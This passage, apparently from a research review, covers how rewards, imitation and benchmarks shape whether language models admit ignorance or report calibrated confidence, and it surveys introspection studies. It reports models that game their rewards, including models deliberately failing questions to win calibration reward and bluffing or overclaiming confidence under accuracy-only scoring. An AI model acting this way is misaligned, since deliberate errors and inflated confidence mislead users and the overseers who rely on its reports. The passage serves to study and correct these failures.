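The same check weakens the study's evidence that the model wasn't just judging questions by their obscurity. The researchers taught the small Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then trained it with the evolution strategy on ordinary trivia. Because the events were invented, the model could not use familiarity from pretraining to tell which answers it had learned. Its score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But it answered 51.09% of them correctly, and its yes-or-no replies about whether it knew the answer matched whether it got the question right 48.97% of the time. Always saying "no" would have matched 48.91% of the time. If these figures describe the same replies, the model denied knowing nearly every answer, including those it had just learned, and the 0.65 depends on the few times it said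 "yes".

A higher score also does not guarantee sensible behaviour. In Chinese, the trained model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but the figures imply that it claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got wrong. A measure that ignores how readily a model says "yes" shows whether the model has useful information about itself, but users also need the model to say "yes" at the right rate.

### Imitation or the choice of examples

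Models trained by imitation bluff mostly because their examples express knowledge the models lack. Kang and colleagues changed only which questions had "I don't know" as the answer, and the model went from abstaining at random to abstaining more on unfamiliar questions. GPT-3 learned to give useful confidence ratings from the same kind of loss that trains models to copy confident answers. These changes to the labels worked even though the models were still trained by imitation, which is evidence against blaming imitation itself.

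Matched examples still do not make imitation reliable. They teach a model to reproduce a record of its successes and failures on particular questions, and the easiest pattern to learn from that record may be the subject, the wording or the overall rate of refusal. GRPO's higher score in Park's comparison suggests that training with a reward can elicit more self-knowledge from the same model than copying labels does. But PPO did worse than copying, so the advantage depends on which reward method is used. The comparison also covers only one small model, and the rewards credited right answers as well as correct judgements.

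## Rewarding a model for judging its own chances correctly

Fine-tuning on matched examples teaches a model from a record of its past successes and failures. Reinforcement learning scores each new answer as the model gives it, so the feedback always concerns what the model can do now. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) also prefer reinforcement learning because the reward can use just the outcome, right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning needs the model's chance of being right as a label. Since nobody can observe the true chance, the label has to be an estimate, and errors in the estimates limit what the model can learn.

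### How a reward teaches a model when to abstain

Several of the experiments described here use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, and the model writes eight replies to each of two questions:

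| Replies | Average score | Right answer, compared with average | "I don't know", compared with average | Wrong answer, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −1.25 | +2.25 | +1.25 | −1.75 |
| 7 right, 1 "I don't know" | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | – |

Rewarding a model for judging its own chances correctly makes it more likely to say "I don't know" to questions it usually gets wrong and less likely to say it to questions it usually gets right. A model trained by imitation learns this distinction only if someone has first matched the "I don't know" answers in its training examples to the gaps in its knowledge.

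The result depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer scored 0, as "I don't know" does, the average score for the first question would be 0.25. Both responses would be equally far below that average, so training would discourage them equally.

The rule given earlier for image systems finds the right threshold for a given penalty. A developer can also start from the threshold and choose the penalty to match. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

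$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

An answer's average score is positive only when its chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores −0.6.

In the 100-question example, a model that guesses on the 40 questions it doesn't know the answers to gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, for a score of −20. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. Under accuracy-only scoring, guessing would score 70 on average and declining would score 60.

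### Rewarding the confidence the model states

A fixed penalty suits one purpose, but a doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence, and let each user decide what to accept. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, researchers at MIT gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

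$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also raises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

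This reward is closely related to the abstention rule. Suppose a test draws its threshold $t$ at random after the model has stated its confidence, and counts the answer only if the confidence is at least $t$. If the test draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, the average scores are

$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

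These are the same scores as in the formula for $R$. Training on the Brier reward therefore prepares a model for the whole range of penalties at once. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that averaging the abstention rule over thresholds gives a reward under which no report does better than an honest one, as long as the weighting is non-negative and continuous and has a finite integral.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

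A calibration reward can make a model less useful if it pays better to be certainly wrong than possibly right. A model that deliberately gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The table compares this trick, under four rewards, with an honest attempt:

| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 90% chance | Deliberate mistake, 0% confidence |
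|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0 |

Only the second reward makes an honest attempt better than a deliberate mistake in both cases. With the doubled Brier penalty, a deliberate mistake scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%, and with the logarithmic penalty the cut-off is about 65%. All four rewards use a proper scoring rule for the confidence, so a proper rule alone doesn't ensure that an honest attempt scores best when the model can also choose its answer.

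Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and give a simple condition for preventing it. Besides using a proper scoring rule, a developer must ensure that, when confidence is near zero, a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one. The ordinary Brier penalty just meets this condition, since both answers score 0. The doubled penalty fails it because the right answer scores −1. Tan and colleagues also trained models with rewards that fail the condition and found that some deliberately failed selected questions in practical datasets.

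Among the rewards that meet the condition, a developer can still choose which kind of error to penalize more. The Brier penalty is the same for being 20 points too confident as for being 20 points too cautious. One alternative that Tan and colleagues study gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, overstating its confidence by 20 points lowers its expected reward nearly three times as much as understating it by 20. Models trained with such rewards tended to err in the intended direction.

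### What calibration rewards achieved

The MIT researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and used questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information. After training on 20,000 questions, they tested it on the same kind of question and on six other collections, including trivia, mathematics and graduate science:

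| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error, other collections | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
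| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows the results of rewarding only right answers. The model's calibration error and Brier score both equal its error rate of 0.37, as expected of a model that claims near-certainty about everything. The same pattern appears on the other collections, where the model was wrong 46% of the time. Its overall calibration error on the training task still fell because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence, even though that confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

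Adding the Brier penalty largely fixed this on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to the other collections, where the calibration error was 0.21. That is about half the untrained model's error, but still large enough to mislead a user who took the model's stated confidence literally. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so that its confidences in them added up to more than 100%.

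The model had also learned to write an analysis of its doubts before giving a number, but the reward contributed much more to the gains than this extra writing did. Without the analysis, the model's calibration error on the training task was 0.09. The model trained only for right answers had an error of 0.34 even when the researchers asked it to write the same kind of analysis.

The classifier in the third row is a second model, given ordinary supervised training on the first model's answers, each marked right or wrong. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it matched the Brier-trained model's calibration error of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the model's own results, which supervised training can also use. The reward's clearest advantage was on new subjects, where the Brier-trained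 model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier's did in both experiments.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided deliberate mistakes in a different way. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model answered a trivia question. The researchers then held the answer fixed and used a logarithmic score to reward only the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, so the model could not raise its reward by changing the answer. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and its accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity did as well on calibration error but had a lower AUROC, 0.82.

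Transfer was again uneven. Training on trivia reduced the model's calibration error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, the error went from 0.28 to 0.29, although the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Some models also remained miscalibrated on the trivia they had trained on. One Qwen model's calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.13, and another's fell from 0.53 to 0.15. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so these results may not apply to much larger ones.

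### Fewer errors and fewer answers

A model that declines more questions makes fewer mistakes, but it can also withhold answers it has. CalibraRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, tries to limit this by making the reward for abstaining depend on how the model's other replies to the same question turned out. It treats the model's accuracy $p_x$ on question $x$ as unknown and estimates it from the answers in the group. The reward for "I don't know" is

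$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,\bigl[2\Pr(p_x < 0.5) - 1\bigr]$$

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, each minus half the Brier penalty, which uses the average token probability as the model's confidence. A wrong answer therefore never scores above −1, so the model can't gain by making a deliberate mistake. The score for abstaining depends on how many of the six answers in the group were right. If one was right, there is a 94% probability that the model's accuracy is below one half, and abstaining scores 0.44. If five were right, abstaining scores −0.44.

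Zhang and colleagues tested two chat models on three collections of factual questions and gave each model five Wikipedia passages per question. Their published scores imply the following results for the Llama model, averaged over the collections, per 100 questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 32.9 | 30.7 | 36.5 | 2.2 | −59 |
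| R-Tuning (imitation of matched examples) | 30.5 | 16.1 | 53.4 | 14.5 | −18 |
| Reward of 1 for right answers only | 53.8 | 46.1 | 0.1 | 7.7 | −85 |
| TruthRL (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong) | 42.2 | 20.3 | 37.5 | 21.9 | −19 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 | 21.8 | −7 |

The model that earned points only for right answers almost never abstained. CalibraRL gave 32 fewer wrong answers than that model, but also 18 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a user who can easily check answers might prefer the model that guesses. Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL gave fewer wrong answers, but its number of right answers fell by about as much. CalibraRL did better on the Qwen model, with 40 right and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with TruthRL's 38 and 23.

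With a penalty of 3, every score in the table is negative, so a model that refused everything would beat them all. None of these models had trained for that penalty. The result shows that models learn to abstain at roughly the level of caution their reward sets. A developer who needs more caution has to train for it or apply a stricter threshold to the model's confidence.

CalibraRL also reduced calibration error by 31% on average over the two models and three collections, but probably not by making the models less confident. On questions people had typed into a search engine, the Llama model's error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 43% to 69%. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 75% to 88%. Calibration improved because the model stopped answering many questions it would have got wrong.

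Starting with imitation did not help here. After R-Tuning followed by CalibraRL, 60% of the Llama model's answers were right, compared with 69% after CalibraRL alone. Goldberg had suggested teaching "I don't know" by imitation before using rewards, but these chat models could already abstain when told to. The MIT researchers found a more mixed effect in mathematics. They first fine-tuned their base model on 500 solutions with analyses of possible errors written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the final calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy on those subjects from 51% to 44%.

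### Why preference training can reward overconfidence

Most chat models also train on people's preferences between replies, which can make them overconfident. People comparing two replies often cannot check the facts, so they may prefer the one that sounds more confident. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models that stand in for human raters also tend to give higher scores to confident replies.

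Even a modest preference of this kind moves the best report away from the truth. Suppose the reward combines a Brier penalty with a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The expected reward is then highest at

$$q = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

or at 100% if the sum is greater. With a bonus of 0.4, a model that has a 60% chance of being right does best to claim 80%. If there is no Brier penalty at all, it does best to claim certainty about everything.

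Leng and colleagues tried to remove this bias by retraining the reward model to favour confidence only when the answer was right. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, the two versions of this method had calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, little different from the untrained model's 0.35. Scoring confidence directly against the answer key worked far better.

The reward used to train GPT-4 did not depend on accurate probabilities, so its probabilities could become less accurate without lowering the reward. Its loss of calibration after reinforcement learning, described earlier, therefore does not show that rewards always damage calibration.

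### How tests encourage developers to build models that guess

Developers choose rewards partly to do well on public tests. In the first half of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give the lower bound on a base model's errors. In the second half, they argue that later training has not removed more of these errors because most tests count only right answers. Georgia Tech, where Vempala teaches, has announced a *Nature* article in which the same four authors make this claim in the title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

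If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better choice on a test that scores only accuracy. A penalty of 1/364 of a point for each wrong answer would cancel this advantage. Without a penalty, over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will rank above an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know.

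Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |
| Right minus 3 × wrong | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model declined to answer more often, but the answers it did give were still wrong slightly more often than right.

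Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not change developers' incentives while accuracy-only scores dominate leaderboards and the reports that accompany new models. They want the main tests to penalise confident errors and to state the penalty in the question. For example, the instructions could give 1 point for a correct answer, take away 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 for "I don't know". A model could then work out that it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and testers could check whether it becomes more cautious as the stated penalty rises.

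Kalai and colleagues' argument has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that training with an accuracy-only reward directly affects the model, which the experiments with Qwen and Llama models confirm. The second is that public tests affect models indirectly, by influencing what developers choose to optimise. They offer no experiment on this second part. Their own example also shows that developers can resist the pressure, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half the questions and lost two points of accuracy.

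Stating the penalty also will not make a model adjust to it. The models that Wang and colleagues tested kept answering nearly every hard question even when told of heavy penalties. A test with stated penalties would expose this failure, but to correct it, a developer would probably have to train the model under many different penalties.

### What is known about the leading models of 2026

The SimpleQA comparison covers two small models from 2025, so it provides little evidence about the best models of 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports contain little information about calibration.

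The independent experiments described earlier provide partial evidence. In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish only to some degree between trivia questions they could answer and those they couldn't. In Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzle, GPT-5.5's responses rarely included a clarifying question.

These results cannot show whether imitation or reward is responsible, because all of these models went through both and their developers have not published versions saved after each stage. A high abstention rate could come from example refusals, a penalty for wrong answers or an instruction added at the end. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini cannot identify the cause either, because they differ in much more than how their developers scored abstention.

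### Questions without an answer key

A calibration reward requires someone or something to decide whether the answer was right, and most of the successes so far come from short answers that a program can check. Even then, the checker affects what the model learns. The MIT researchers marked answers to their paragraph questions by exact wording, so a correct answer in different words gets a zero. The model therefore earns the most reward by reporting its probability of matching the answer key, which may be lower than its probability of being right. In mathematics, they had to train only on problems with numerical answers because the checking program's errors made training unstable.

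An essay, a legal opinion or a piece of advice may have no answer key. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in proposing a calibration penalty, and suggests using agreement among a model's own answers, or among several models, in place of a known correct answer. That would reward a model for confidence in any mistake it makes consistently. A second problem is that the penalty uses the plain distance between the confidence and the outcome instead of the squared distance. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a model with a 70% chance of being right would then score best by claiming 100%.

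Tan and colleagues describe another approach, a 2026 method that scores a long reply sentence by sentence. The model states its confidence in each sentence, a judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct, and a logarithmic reward scores the confidence against the judge's verdict. This extends calibration to biographies and other factual writing, but the model learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The method also leaves open how to score a sentence that gives a recommendation or an interpretation.

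Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model trained on human preferences could judge whether answers are correct when no rule can. If a confident tone biases that judge, it will mark assured answers as right more often than it should. The model being trained would then learn that sounding sure raises its chance of being marked right, and its high confidence would look well calibrated when measured against the judge's verdicts.

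## Whether a model that reports its limits is drawing on knowledge of itself

A calibration reward pays a model for judging its own chances correctly, whatever information the judgement rests on. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" when someone asks who was mayor of Ghent in 1931, and it would indeed have got the name wrong. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The question looks hard for anyone, because few people know the names of mayors from the 1930s.
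- AI models in general fail on such questions, and the model has read many accounts of chatbots inventing obscure names.
- The model detects something about its own state, such as the lack of any stored answer.

The explanations predict different replies in three kinds of test:

| Basis for "I don't know" | A task that is easy for people but hard for AI models | A question that this model can answer but similar models can't | The same question, with the model's internal activity altered |
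|---|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | Answers confidently | Declines | Reply stays the same |
| AI models usually fail | Declines | Declines | Reply stays the same |
| The model's own state | Declines if it detects a problem | Answers | Reply changes |

Ordinary evaluation scores barely separate these explanations. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 50 right, each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong, and both get the remaining 30 wrong. A confidence score that only counts how many of the two models get a question right contains nothing specific to either one. Yet it separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. It does no better than chance on the 20 questions that only one model gets right, but those are the questions that test self-knowledge. On questions of this kind, Kadavath's two models showed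 only a small difference in P(IK).

### Models describing their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's description of itself is about that particular model. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, covering demographic bias, giving in to pressure, ability in different subjects, cheating on tasks, lying, misuse and breaking rules while acting as an agent. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran each leading model with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

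One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned correct answers to exam questions in each subject after a user pushed back. The researchers also asked the model to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject, so its predictions did not indicate in which subjects it was more likely to give in.

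The table shows average correlations over the evaluations and models, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are no help:

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their reports about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (an outside model given the same record) |
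| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their predictions about themselves) |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the generic question worked about equally well. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, which means self-prediction had almost no advantage.

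Naming the model did change the level of its predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given only a description and by 9 points when given the exact items. But on the test of ability, models predicted higher scores for themselves, which is more worrying for a user who wants to know the models' limits. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so they present it as descriptive.

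The leading models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with a confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Labels for "I don't know" go out of date in the same way when fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. Training on rates for whole situations improved predictions of those rates, but not predictions from the exact test items.

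These results concern behaviour at large, and they say much less about knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to one model:

$$\text{Model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.80 and $c$ is 0.90, the share is 0.21. The share reached about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, but only about 0.04 on the test of ability, because largely the same subjects were hard for the different models. Even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly have beaten a generic prediction on the ability test.

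That test also required forecasts of success rates over whole subjects. A model that can't forecast its score in virology may still detect that it doesn't recognise a particular name. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a fact about one prompt can be present in a model's activity while it processes that prompt, but a rate over many situations is not present in any single run.

### Features for known and unknown names

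In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found activity of this kind using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

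Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while a feature for known names responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The features for unknown names were also more active on songs released after the models were trained.

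To find out whether the features affect what a model does, the researchers strengthened them while the 2-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names:

| Change to the model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| None | It refused some questions in every category |
| Strengthen the feature for unknown names | It refused nearly all of them |
| Strengthen the feature for known names | It refused slightly fewer |
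| Remove the unknown-name feature from the model's weights | It refused far fewer |

Strengthening the feature for unknown names also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

This is good evidence that refusals can depend on an internal signal, since the questions stayed the same. The features that controlled refusals in the chat model were also present in the base model, so the signal came from imitation. Fine-tuning apparently connected this existing signal of familiarity to the words "I don't know".

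The experiment doesn't show how specific that familiarity is to one model, because nearly every language model is trained on text about LeBron James and none is trained on text about an invented player. A stricter test would use two models trained on different sets of names and check whether each model's features match the names in its own training text.

Recognising a name is also easier than knowing whether one has the fact a user wants. Among questions that a chat model had tried to answer, the best feature Ferrando and colleagues found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

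The signal affected the model's behavior more than its description of itself. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted its answer only slightly in the expected direction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also measured behavior, and found that altering a confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B changed how often it abstained.

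### Recognition without introspection

An earlier Anthropic study traced the internal circuit that a model uses to distinguish names it knows from names it doesn't. According to Lindsey, who took part in the study, this circuit seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the name. Similarly, a library catalogue can show that the library has no copy of a book without anyone checking the shelves, but it can also list a book that someone has lost.

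Lindsey warns that a model can answer questions about its knowledge using a separate self-modelling circuit, without introspecting on its own activity. Ferrando and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Later parts of the Gemma models retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and strengthening the feature for unknown names reduced that attention. Recognition seems to come before retrieval and help control it, so the model doesn't just search for a fact and report that it found nothing.

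A separate circuit can still give a useful warning that is specific to the model, because what it recognises depends on that model's training. But it will fail when the name is familiar and the model lacks the requested fact. This is common with famous people, because users can ask so many obscure questions about them.

Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must change if the state it describes changes. The state must influence the description internally, so the model can't infer the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in the state before putting it into words. By this definition, a model is not introspecting if it reads several of its own sampled answers and lowers its confidence because they disagree, though the result may be useful.

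### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, which raised GPT-4o's share of correct predictions from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, which they took as evidence that it had privileged access to its own workings. The method did not succeed on more complex tasks.

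*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each harder for the other to predict. According to Lindsey's summary of the results, models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model has no extra advantage in predicting itself once this similarity is taken into account.

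An outsider that resembles the model as closely as possible would therefore be a better comparison than GPT-4o was for Llama. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but does not think these experiments show that it is aware of its own processing. The difference may not matter much to the user when a model admits ignorance. A model that can predict it would fail by running through how it would answer gives a useful warning, even if it isn't observing its own state.

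### Altering a model's activity and asking what it notices

Lindsey's own experiments address the objection about outsiders by changing the state that the model has to report. In the main experiment, he recorded a Claude model's activity when it was about to discuss a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

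Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials, even with the best injection strength and at the best position, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. These results support a causal link between the injected state and the report.

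Base models, which are trained only to predict text, did no better than chance because they often reported injections that had not happened. Lindsey concludes that later training is important for bringing out the ability to detect injections, though differences between the models make it hard to say which part of training matters.

A second experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier internal activity to judge its own words. The researcher forced the model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the reply an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity before the reply, it more often said the word was intentional. The model was apparently checking the word against what it had been about to say. A similar check could in principle help it tell a remembered answer from a guess.

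Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show why success on such tests can be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activity while it read one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the model's activity at the point where it answers.

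| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Picking one of the nine sentences at random would be correct 11.1% of the time. Early in training, the information was easy to find in the model's activity, but the model could not report it. The finished base model could report it, which shows that some reporting of internal changes develops without chat training. This doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, since choosing among nine sentences is a different task from noticing and naming an unannounced thought.

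But the alteration left such an obvious trace that a classifier could partly detect it even in an untrained network. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed by using one easily available signal, without any general ability to inspect itself. A missing fact may leave a much fainter trace than an artificial change four times the size of the model's typical activity.

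### Whose ignorance a chatbot expresses

All these experiments treat the "I" in a reply as referring to the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a dialogue system is better understood as playing a character. Its training text contains many kinds of speaker, and the prompt and conversation indicate which kind should speak next. On this view, "I don't know" is primarily something the character would say.

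The character and the model can know different things. A chatbot asked to play a medieval doctor may say it has never heard of antibiotics, although the model can explain how they work. A model playing a well-informed assistant may also invent an answer it doesn't know, because such an assistant would have one. The argument against imitation applies here too, with the character in place of the demonstrator.

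Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When asked for the current champions, it names France, the 2018 winners. A knowledgeable person today would know the right answer or admit to being out of date. The model instead plays someone speaking from an earlier time, who has no reason to doubt the answer.

They also describe a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up and asks for the object several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers. It had never settled on one, so its claim to have an object in mind described the character in the game and not a state of the model.

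Semantic confidence can be measured without relying on what the character says or deciding whether the system has beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system's sampled answers vary when it is making things up, but stay the same when it has stored a false fact.

The role-play view and the evidence for internal signals are compatible. Ferrando and colleagues found that a feature of the base model controls when the chat assistant declines to answer, so what the assistant says it doesn't know depends partly on what the model doesn't know. Training a model to say "I don't know" to the questions that particular model can't answer strengthens this connection by design. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and say it is unclear how later training affects their role-play account. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie particular internal states to the assistant character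 rather than to the user or anyone else in a conversation.

Researchers could test whether a model's reports of its limits draw on knowledge of itself by asking the same model to answer as itself, as an expert and as a beginner. If the model's internal features for known and unknown names stayed the same while its replies changed, the replies would reflect the character's knowledge. An admission of ignorance would be evidence about the model only in roles where the replies matched the features.

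### Wording answers to match internal uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising where their knowledge ends. They limit the claim to short questions with clear answers, asked of models that cannot look anything up.

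Their case rests on discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the studies they review, the AUROC for this is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them, and this share would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

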